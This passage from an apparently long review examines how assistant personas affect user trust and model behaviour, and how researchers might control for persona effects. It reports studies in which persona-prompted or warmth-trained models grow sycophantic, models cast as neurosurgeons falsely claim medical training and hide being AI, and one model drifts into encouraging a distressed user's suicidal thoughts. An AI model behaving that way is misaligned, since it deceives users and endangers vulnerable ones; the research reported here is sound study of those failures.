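Warmth did raise trust somewhat, but nearly all of the increase came between the minimal and medium levels. Going from medium to maximal warmth added only about 0.06 points, which was not significant. Making an assistant cold could therefore reduce trust, but making a friendly assistant even friendlier would add little. This might be another reason why the sociable chatbot of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues earned no more trust than its less sociable counterpart, which was factual but not cold.

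The experiment probably exaggerates these effects compared with ordinary use. Participants saw all nine versions in one session, which made the differences obvious, whereas most users would see only one. The instructions also changed the answers. A chatbot with minimal competence presumably gave worse answers, so it was reasonable for participants to trust it less.

Kadambi and colleagues also had participants discuss different topics, including biology, American history and relationships. They write in their summary that personal topics made the effects stronger. In the detailed results, however, topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

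### Personality without trust

A chatbot with a distinct personality may seem more human, but people do not trust all personalities equally. The eight chatbots in *The Bots of Persuasion* were each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. All were called Alex and asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity.

Trust did not differ significantly across all eight chatbots, but participants trusted the pessimistic ones slightly less than the optimistic ones, by 0.22 points. They also found the pessimistic chatbots less competent and felt worse after talking to them. However, they tended to give more of a virtual €10 to the charity when the chatbot was pessimistic, though this difference was borderline significant (p = .05).

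Across all the chatbots, participants who trusted theirs more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust, so the result does not mean that distrust made people generous. The pessimistic chatbots talked about loss and death, while the optimistic ones told success stories. Participants may have given more after talking to a pessimistic chatbot because the cause seemed more urgent, even though they liked the chatbot less. An experimenter who looked only at donations would have ranked the pessimistic chatbots above the optimistic ones, although participants trusted them less.

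Personality can also be hard to convey. In a separate check, only about a quarter of participants recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. Optimism may have made them sound confident regardless of their other instructions. The experiment therefore tested optimism and pessimism much better than it tested authority.

### Comfort and caution

Human-likeness might make people less careful with an assistant, even if it does not make them believe it more. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes how Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants. People who saw their assistant as more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk; the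 two were related mainly through enjoyment.

Chen argues that users cannot easily assess the technology behind an assistant, so they judge it by how comfortable they feel. That is plausible, but a survey cannot establish the claim in the headline, because participants were not assigned to a more or less human-like voice. People who already enjoy their assistant may come to think of it as human-like, and people who worry little about privacy may enjoy it more. Showing that changing the voice makes users less cautious would require an experiment.

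Interviews suggest a similar feeling of comfort. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) describes a study in which Swiss office workers used three AI assistants in virtual reality: one that replied only in short texts, a small desk robot with a voice, and a life-sized human avatar called Johan or Johanna. In the experiment on pay, which used these names, participants gave the human-like avatars more money than the plainer assistants.

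Many of the workers said they felt more comfortable with the avatar, which the researchers interpret as greater trust and confidence. They turned to face it, greeted it and said "please" and "thank you", while most stared at the screen when they spoke to the desk robot. They were also more forgiving of the avatar when it failed to understand them.

One worker gave the desk robot short, precise instructions but expected Johanna, the more human-like assistant, to work out what was meant, as a colleague would. This could cause problems, because having a human body does not necessarily make an assistant better at understanding vague instructions. Cambridge Judge Business School also reports that people were especially disappointed when an impressive avatar performed slowly or inaccurately. Some found the avatar unsettling, and others felt that relying on such a human-like assistant made their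 own work seem worthless.

Interviews can show what people felt, but not how common or how strong those feelings were. The assistants also differed in several ways at once. The avatar had a face, a body, clothes and a name, so it is unclear which of these features made the workers comfortable.

### Minority speech styles

People speak like members of particular groups, so making an assistant sound more human can mean giving it a social identity. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an AI more when it talks like their own community. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 487 people who use queer slang.

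Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept an AI agent's suggestion or work out the answer alone. One agent wrote in standard American English, and the other in the participant's own speech style. GPT-4 had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers kept only phrases that at least four of five reviewers recognised as the intended style.

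Speakers of African American English trusted the standard English agent more than the one that used their own dialect, by 0.19 standard deviations. They also accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12) and were more satisfied with it. The agent that used their dialect did not give them a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being connected to someone.

Users of queer slang felt more social presence with the agent that used it, by 0.23 standard deviations. But they did not trust that agent more, and they found it more frustrating. They accepted its suggestions slightly less often, though this difference was not significant. As in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, an agent could seem more like a person without gaining trust.

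The participants' comments suggest two explanations for the lower trust. Some felt the AI was mocking or stereotyping them, and one disliked the idea of an AI using African American English if its programmer was not Black. Others associated standard English with intelligence and professionalism. The second explanation fits the tutoring experiment by Jones and Zellou, in which students rated Spanish-accented voices as less competent. It would mean the lower trust partly reflected prejudice against the dialect, which can also affect people who speak it.

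Participants were reacting to a machine's imitation of their dialect, and those who called it unnatural may have been right, so the result does not show that people distrust human speakers of that dialect. It also does not show which agent led to better decisions, because Basoah and colleagues measured how often participants accepted suggestions, not whether the suggestions they accepted were correct.

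### Separating gender from human-likeness

Because most people are seen as male or female, it is hard to make an assistant more human-like without also giving it a gender. In the interview study, for example, neither the text assistant nor the desk robot had a man's or woman's name, but the human-like avatar was named either Johan or Johanna. If workers trusted the avatar more, they might have been responding to its human-likeness, its gender, or both.

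The six-country experiment had a milder version of the same problem. "Alex" can be a man's or a woman's name in English, but its equivalents in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese may suggest one gender more strongly. If so, the name's gender might explain part of the difference between countries. People can attribute a gender to an agent even from text alone. Basoah and colleagues gave their agents no face or voice, yet one participant wrote about "her answers" and another described a personal connection with "him".

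Experiments on gender have the reverse problem, because the male and female versions may not seem equally human. Participants in the pay experiment saw Johanna as less human-like than Johan, whereas in earlier research that Bazazi and colleagues cite, people saw female bots as more human-like than male ones. Such differences can be mistaken for an effect of gender. Suppose people see a female avatar as 0.3 standard deviations less human than a male one, and trust rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of human-likeness. The female avatar would score about 0.09 lower on trust, even if nobody cared about its gender.

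If the female version seemed more human, it would gain the same 0.09. Two experiments could therefore produce opposite results on gender because the female voice sounded more human in one and the male voice did in the other. This might explain some of the conflicting results on robots, but not the largest differences unless the versions were very unequal in human-likeness.

Removing gender cues does not solve the problem, because doing so may also make an assistant seem less human. The "ambiguous" voice in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* seemed less human, and the plain assistant that Brünker and colleagues tested may have too.

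An experimenter could separate the effects of perceived gender and human-likeness by using male and female versions of both a natural voice and an obviously synthetic one. If gender affected trust only because one version seemed more human, listeners should trust the male and female versions equally when they rate them as equally human. The experiment would need several voices of each kind.

Research in Nass's tradition gives a hint of what such an experiment might find. Participants accepted a male-sounding computer's suggestion more often than a female-sounding one's, even though both voices were obviously synthetic. A voice apparently doesn't have to sound human for its gender to affect compliance, although nobody has shown that the two voices seemed equally human.

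## Does a persona change how the model itself behaves?

A persona can change a model's behavior if it is included in the model's input. A language model usually receives its persona as text in the system prompt, a set of instructions it processes before the user's first message. If those instructions begin "You are Julie, a warm and patient assistant", the model produces the kind of text such a character might write. When experimenters change a robot's voice but keep its script, any difference in trust must come from the listener. Giving a language model a new name or character, however, can change its answers as well as people's reactions to them.

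A persona that exists only in the interface, such as a voice setting or an avatar, does not change how the model behaves. As in the phone experiment by Busby and colleagues, the model treats the same words the same way whichever voice reads out its replies.

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe a case in which designers had to choose between a persona that changes only the voice and one that also changes behaviour. An AI agent for live events had a male voice, and a faculty member asked whether it could also have a female one. Brennan and Cheong objected that the two versions would behave identically, so people would be choosing only which gender they preferred to hear. They suggested a second agent with its own personality instead, but recognised that making the female agent warmer and more deferential would build a stereotype into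 its behaviour.

A company can also train a persona into a model using examples of the desired manner. Both prompting and training can affect how honest and deferential the model is, though not always in the direction stereotypes suggest.

### Romantic companions

In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) tested whether a gendered persona makes a model more sycophantic. They used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). In the system prompt, they instructed the model to adopt the identity of the user's husband, boyfriend, wife, girlfriend or partner.

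The model then judged whether situations such as "You apologize to me even when you know you haven't done anything wrong" were abusive or controlling. The correct answer was always yes. Grogan and colleagues asked each question in three versions, one without a hint, one with the user suggesting the right answer, and one with the user suggesting the wrong answer.

A model that follows the user will do well with right hints and badly with wrong ones. The sycophancy score compares the size of this gap with and without a persona. It simplifies to:

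Score = (P_right − P_wrong) / (B_right − B_wrong) − 1

Here, P is the model's accuracy with the persona, B is its accuracy without one, and the label shows which hint the user gave. Suppose a model without a persona is 90% accurate after correct hints and 70% accurate after wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If its accuracy with the "husband" persona is 90% and 60%, the gap is 30 points and the score is 0.5, meaning the user had 50% more influence.

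Both Llama 3 models gave way to the user more with a persona than without one. In the controlling situations, male personas gave way the most and female personas the least, although Grogan and colleagues had expected female personas to be more sycophantic. Overall, the Llama 2 models gave way less with a persona than without one.

The scores can exaggerate the size of these effects. If the gap is 2 points without a persona and 6 with the husband persona, the score is 2, the same as if the gap had grown from 20 points to 60. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many answers changed. The ranking of male and female personas isn't affected, because both share the same baseline.

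The Llama 2 results are also hard to interpret because those models often refused to answer. The 13-billion-parameter version left almost 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered, and refusals don't count toward the score.

Even for Llama 3, the result may reflect beliefs about relationships more than deference. In many of the situations, the user mistreats the model's character. People may be less ready to see a man as the victim of a controlling partner, and a model that has learned this from human writing could be easier to persuade to abandon the right answer when it plays a husband. The experiment therefore does not show that an ordinary assistant called James would be more sycophantic than one called Julie.

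### Gender in newer models

Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, tested six models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted each model to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, then gave it 117 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. For each case, the model chose a diagnosis and indicated whether the patient's gender was relevant to it.

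The doctor's gender rarely affected whether the diagnosis was right. GPT-4.1 was either right under all three genders or wrong under all three in 114 of the 117 cases, and the least consistent model did so in 107. Judgements about the patient's gender varied more: Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in 22 cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 48.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. But Llama 3.1 8B called the patient's gender relevant significantly more often when given a male doctor persona than when given a female one. GPT-4.1 showed a significant difference only on the easier cases.

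A gender label thus had little effect on questions with a clear right answer, and more on matters of judgement. No user disagreed with the model, so the experiment did not test sycophancy and cannot show whether the Llama 3 result applies to newer systems.

### Agreeable characters

A persona's character may matter more than its gender. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 small models that anyone can download. They measured how agreeable each persona was by having the model rate it on a 40-item personality questionnaire covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy.

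Each persona then answered 4,950 prompts on 33 topics. In each prompt, a user gave an opinion and asked the model to agree. Software scored each reply as 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. However, those same nine models were less sycophantic with a persona, on average, than as a generic assistant. The table shows five of the 13:

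| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy | Sycophancy without a persona | Average sycophancy with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39% | 40% |

These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A kind mediator persona may agree with users more than a harsh critic persona does, while both agree less than the generic assistant.

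Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character helps the model keep its position when a user pushes for agreement. But the scoring could explain the result too, because the software searched for keywords and patterns and could have missed agreement that a character expressed in an unusual way. The prompts also concerned opinions, many of which have no correct answer, and agreeing with a reasonable opinion is not necessarily sycophantic.

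To combine agreeableness and sycophancy in one number, Shah and colleagues propose the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

TTG = (S_p − S_base) × (1 + A_p)

S_p is the model's sycophancy rate with the persona, S_base is its rate without one, and A_p is the persona's agreeableness from 0 to 1. If S_p − S_base is positive, the persona made the model more sycophantic. Multiplying this difference by A_p is supposed to make it larger for agreeable personas.

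The gap measure works badly when personas reduce sycophancy, as most did. If a model's baseline sycophancy rate is 0.36, a disagreeable persona (A = 0.2) with a rate of 0.10 gets a gap of −0.31, while an agreeable persona (A = 0.8) with a rate of 0.15 gets −0.38. The agreeable persona therefore looks more truthful even though it agreed with users more often. Subtracting the baseline rate from the persona's rate (S_p − S_base) avoids this problem.

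The models had at most 20 billion parameters, and the largest showed the opposite pattern, with agreeable personas slightly less sycophantic. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy may therefore be weaker in the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### Experts and professionals

Companies often give an assistant a profession, hoping to get better answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in tests on six models, expert personas lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Shorter descriptions of the expert lowered scores less.

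Brennan and Cheong found no such loss when they gave one underlying model 17 different characters, but they used much easier questions, such as one about the Great Wall of China. All the characters got the facts right but differed in what else they mentioned. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character written as an advanced physics student added that a computer's arithmetic gives a slightly different result. A sceptical character and an earnest one gave nearly the same advice about a colleague who took credit for the user's work, but only the sceptic recommended collecting evidence before going to a manager. Each character answered each question only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

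A profession can have a much larger effect on what a model writes about itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 models with four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. A truthful answer would mention that the system was an AI or that its knowledge came from training on text. Another model checked 19,200 answers for any such acknowledgement:

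| Persona in the system prompt | Answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Only 3.8% of the "neurosurgeons" disclosed that they were AI in answer to the first question. Some described medical school, a surgical residency and thousands of operations. These falsehoods matter, even though the system prompt supplied the false identity, because users could reasonably give more weight to medical advice from someone with that experience.

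The test directly measures one kind of honesty, but it does not show that neurosurgery itself makes models less honest. The neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser's mentioned only helping hundreds of clients. The longer human biography may have caused the difference. The user also did not ask directly whether the system was an AI, and doing so might have produced more disclosure.

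Diep then added instructions to the neurosurgeon's prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The general instruction may have had little effect because it did not specify whether honesty should override the role. The specific one still left a third of answers without any disclosure, and its effect on individual models ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90.

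### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied a persona that consists only of a warm manner. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The warm models remained AI assistants, with no new name, gender or profession.

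Across four sets of questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average.

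The gap was still 6.8 points, more than half its full size, when users expressed neither a belief nor an emotion for the model to defer to. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less accurate in general, and also more sycophantic.

The loss would have been easy to miss on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, where the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training, though one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

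Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth rather than the extra training caused the problem.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It reports that much of the decline after training on the same source of conversations came from the conversations themselves, which differed from the models' earlier training, and not from the warm rewriting. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models' results, unless the direct style improved their accuracy enough to offset the decline.

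The critics also found that rewarding models for empathy made them more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at stating their beliefs honestly. The effects varied by task, model and training method, so the size of the harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment may not apply to other ways of making an assistant warm.

Warmth could also let gender stereotypes affect a model's honesty. Brennan and Cheong warn that if a company trained its female persona to be warmer than its male one, people who chose the female persona might get less accurate answers. This difference would come from the training, although it would look like an effect of gender.

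### Personas inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it produces text. The roles' activations differed most along a single dimension. The default assistant was near one end, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and dramatic characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other.

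When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, the model adopted other identities more readily. Models also moved in that direction without being pushed during some conversations, particularly with emotionally vulnerable users. In one simulated conversation, a model drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such responses. A persona may therefore behave differently late in a long conversation than it did in a short test.

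In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific components in a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B. They compared the default assistant with four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. When the model played a character, it kept much of the assistant's internal activity and added the character's tone and subject matter. One component, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four characters, but almost never when the model wrote a story about a character.

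This finding fits Brennan and Cheong's observation that different characters gave the same core advice. It also means that a new identity may not remove habits an assistant acquired in training, such as comforting users. It does not contradict the lower sycophancy that Shah and colleagues measured, because comforting someone is different from agreeing with a false claim.

Neither study isolates the effect of gender. The English teacher, Jane, was the character most like the default assistant in tone and subject matter, but this could be because of her job rather than her gender.

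### Facts about the user

A description of the user can also change how deferential a model is. Researchers sometimes call this description a "persona" too, but a company can change it independently of the assistant's persona.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short profile of a fictional user, including age, gender, education and personality. With a profile, the models generally offered more emotional validation. They also challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. On factual questions, a profile did not consistently increase sycophancy.

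The longer debates used only one model, which abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. The model may not have been deferring to the person, because the stories also added new content to the arguments.

A user profile might affect a model's answers because it fits the user, or because having any profile has an effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these explanations by comparing the answers a model gives when it has no profile, the user's own profile, and the profile of someone very different.

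The effect of an assistant's persona can also depend on who the user is. In Grogan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3's male personas gave way much more in controlling situations when the user was a woman than when the user was a man.

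## Should persona effects be controlled for?

Whether to control for persona depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers should control for it if they want to know which underlying model is more honest, because two products usually differ in both model and persona, and users rate the combination. They should leave the persona in if they want to know how people fare with a finished product, because customers get it along with the model. To find out whether an assistant deserves its users' trust, researchers have to compare that trust with the assistant's measured honesty.

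### What is the comparison for?

Ratings that are misleading for one purpose can be useful for another. *Botson* (2026) reports a small study in which participants used GPT-4o both as a voice-only agent and through a robot. On average, they rated the voice-only agent 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83. Since both used the same model, this gap shows nothing about the model, but a company deciding which device to sell should take it seriously. Participants found that conversation flowed better with the voice-only agent, especially because its voice sounded more natural, and customers might well feel the same. On average, participants had no preference when asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers.

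How well people do with a product also differs from how much they like it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" prompt instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two others instructed it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline prompt had no such instructions.

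In one of the experiments, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four personas. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably between personas. In the other, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model and rated the objective persona as less satisfying than the baseline (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5). A company that looked only at satisfaction would reject the objective persona, although there is no sign that it gave worse help with the emails.

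The objective persona was also trusted less than the baseline (3.73 vs. 4.26). Yet when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline. Without such pressure, the two were about equally accurate on a test of general knowledge.

This does not mean that participants preferred wrong answers, because they had little chance to see which persona was more accurate. They discussed questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The objective persona may also have seemed colder. The experiment does show that a persona can receive higher trust ratings than another while scoring lower on a direct test of reliability.

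People may miss an assistant's errors even when they discuss a question that has a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, a model that always argued for the correct answer persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two models were about equally persuasive by the researchers' tests. Users of ordinary assistants often get no such feedback, so their trust may reveal very little about an assistant's honesty.

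To measure whether trust is deserved, researchers need to measure trust and accuracy on the same scale. A trust rating of 4.26, for example, can't be directly compared with an accuracy of 59.6%. One option is to ask users what percentage of the assistant's answers they expect to be correct. If they expect 90% and the assistant gets 84% right, they overestimate it by six percentage points. If a persona raised their expectation to 95% while the answers stayed the same, the gap would widen to 11 points.

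### How a persona affects a rating

A persona can affect ratings through the gender users perceive or by changing what the model writes. The underlying model also affects ratings through what it writes, if users notice that its answers are more honest or useful.

Someone comparing models wants ratings that reflect only the models themselves. Giving both models the same persona removes most of the persona's influence from the comparison, but some may remain because the same instructions can affect two models differently. For example, Shah and colleagues found that agreeable personas made some models more sycophantic and others slightly less so.

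A mediator is a step between a cause and its outcome. If a low-pitched voice leads users to perceive an assistant as male, and they therefore trust its advice more, perceived gender is a mediator. A moderator changes the size or direction of an effect without being a step in it. In Videira and DeAndrea's experiment, the task was a moderator because it determined whether seeming very feminine helped or hurt an assistant's credibility.

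The user's own opinion can also moderate persona effects. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared a model that took an affirmative position on the topic with one that took a critical position. The more affirmative participants' opinions were, the more they trusted the affirmative model (r = 0.29) and the less they trusted the critical one (r = −0.24). Two groups of users could therefore rank the same two assistants in opposite orders, and an average over both groups would depend mainly on how many people from each took part.

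### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users rate assistants from 1 to 7, and their ratings follow a simple rule:

Rating = 2 + 4 × honesty + persona bonus

Honesty is the fraction of an assistant's answers that are honest. Model A has an honesty of 0.90 and a plain persona with no bonus, so it scores 5.60. Model B has an honesty of 0.84, but its appealing persona adds 0.40, so it scores 5.76 and beats the more honest model by 0.16 points.

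Under this rule, the bonus is worth as much as 0.10 of honesty, because 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. The appealing persona can therefore hide any difference in honesty smaller than ten percentage points. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can test both models with both personas:

| | Plain persona | Appealing persona | Effect of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 5.36 | 5.76 | 0.40 |
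| A's lead over B | 0.24 | 0.24 | |

Model A scores 0.24 higher than model B with either persona. A customer survey would contain only two of these four scores, 5.60 for model A and 5.76 for model B, because model A is sold only with the plain persona and model B only with the appealing one. We would see the same two scores if the models were equally honest and the appealing persona added 0.16, so we cannot tell from the survey alone which model is better.

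Even the full table measures the models' effect on ratings, not their honesty. The gap of 0.24 corresponds to six percentage points of honesty only because the invented rule multiplies honesty by 4. Nobody knows the real multiplier, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest it could be close to zero when users can't check the answers. Two models with the same persona would then get nearly the same rating however much they differed in honesty.

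Researchers have used the same design on human teachers. *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness* reanalyses an American experiment in which a man and a woman each taught one group of an online course under their own name and another under the other's name. Students, who met the teachers only online, rated the apparently male teacher 0.80 points higher out of 5 for returning work promptly, although all the groups got their work back at the same time.

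The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of the size of the bias, because only 43 students returned ratings and the evidence for a difference in the overall score was weak (p = 0.12). Uttl and Violo ask in the subtitle of *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers* whether the supposed gender bias amounts to "three unhappy students".

### Why one correction is not enough

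If a persona always added 0.40 points, analysts could measure the bonus once and subtract it from every later rating. But suppose model B's persona adds 0.40 on care tasks, such as comforting someone who is grieving, and loses 0.40 on technical ones. Model A still has the plain persona:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.60 | 5.76 | B, by 0.16 |
| Technical | 5.60 | 4.96 | A, by 0.64 |
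| Equal mix of both | 5.60 | 5.36 | A, by 0.24 |

With an equal mix of care and technical tasks, the bonus averages zero and A's lead is the correct 0.24. But the less honest model scores higher on care tasks, and A's lead on technical tasks is more than twice what it should be. The overall lead is also correct only because the mix is equal. If four-fifths of the ratings came from care tasks, the average bonus would be 0.24 and the two models would tie at 5.60.

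Subtracting 0.40 from all of B's ratings would correct the comparison on care tasks but distort it further on technical tasks, where A's apparent lead would grow to 1.04. The correction has to differ by task, and perhaps by user group.

*Student evaluations of teaching* concludes that universities cannot adjust for gender bias in these evaluations because it depends on too many factors. In 23,001 evaluations from a French university, male students tended to rate male teachers higher, while female students rated men and women similarly, and the bias also varied by subject. In the American experiment, the higher ratings for the apparently male teacher came mainly from female students. The paper's conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI assistants, since a company can give one model several personas far more easily than a university can disguise its teachers.

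### Adjusting for style in public rankings

When analysts can't test every model with every persona, they sometimes try to remove the effect of presentation statistically. On LLM arenas, websites where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, users don't see a name or avatar, but the models still differ in how they write.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and formatting to the statistical model behind the Chatbot Arena ranking. When they did, GPT-4o-mini dropped and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues acknowledged that what to treat as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and that longer answers may also be better ones.

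*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) extended the method to about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

The adjusted ranking was not clearly better. For the 38 models that also had a score on a broad index of capability, the original ranking correlated with the index at 0.72 and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. Across seven capability benchmarks, the comparisons were too uncertain to show which ranking was closer to the models' real abilities.

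Models that used more formatting generally ranked higher (r = 0.60), which could be because voters liked bold text or because better models organised their answers more clearly. In the first case, adjusting for formatting removes a bias, and in the second it removes part of the quality voters were meant to judge. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed can separate these explanations. Until one is done, they recommend publishing the rankings with and without the adjustment.

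Controlling for warmth raises the same difficulty. If users rate a warm assistant higher because they find its explanations easier to follow, the adjusted ratings would leave out a real benefit.

### Adjusting for what users perceived

To compare equally human-like assistants, a study could also ask users after the chat how human the assistant seemed, and then compare ratings only among people who gave the same answer. This adjustment causes two problems, because perceived human-likeness is partly a result of the persona being tested.

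Adjusting for perceived human-likeness can remove part of a persona's real effect. Suppose a persona raises trust by 0.40 points, of which 0.30 comes from making the assistant seem more human. After the adjustment, the persona would appear to add only 0.10. That could be the right figure for someone who wants to know the persona's effect apart from seeming human, but it greatly understates the total effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for later variables like this one is "almost always a bad idea".

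Comparisons between models can have the same problem. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made a chatbot seem human or not, many mentioned how well it understood their perspective. A model that understands its users better may therefore seem more human, and adjusting for human-likeness would understate its advantage.

The adjustment can also make a difference appear where none exists. In a hypothetical experiment with 200 people, half are trusting by nature and half are sceptical. Trusting people rate every assistant 6 for trust and sceptical people rate every assistant 4, so the design has no effect. A random 100 people get a human-like assistant and the other 100 get a machine-like one, with 50 trusting people in each group. The average rating is 5 for both assistants.

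Now suppose that everyone describes the human-like assistant as human, but only the trusting people describe the machine-like one that way. Among those who called their assistant human, the average rating is 5 for the human-like version and 6 for the machine-like version, so human-like design appears to reduce trust by one point. Adjusting for how people describe the assistant undoes the random assignment, because it compares everyone who used the human-like version with only the trusting people who used the machine-like one.

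*Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes both problems, and *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) shows how to separate them mathematically in linear models. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that the resulting error can be any size and in either direction. The paper found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected people by, something the experiment could have affected.

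Researchers often make this mistake by dropping participants who fail a manipulation check. If sceptical listeners are less likely to hear an ambiguous voice as female, removing everyone who misheard it leaves a more trusting group for that voice than for the others. Experimenters should use the check to report how well the manipulation worked and keep everyone in the main analysis.

Adjusting for facts that the persona cannot affect, such as the user's age or previous use of AI, does not cause these problems. Attitudes are harder to account for. For example, an experimenter may want to know whether people with strong gender stereotypes respond differently to a female voice. Asking people about stereotypes before the chat could make them think about gender during it, but if they are asked afterwards, the voice may have influenced their answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in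 experimental designs* (2023) finds that asking only afterwards provides limited information without further assumptions. A separate survey some days earlier might reduce both risks, but it would not work for perceived human-likeness, since people cannot judge an assistant they have not used.

### The case against control

Controlling for persona takes time and money, and the average effects of gender are small. The phone experiment by Busby and colleagues indicates that male and female voices are unlikely to differ much in persuasiveness on average. Human-likeness also had little average effect on trust in the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. If one model is far more honest than another, and users can tell, persona effects this small are unlikely to change which model they rate higher.

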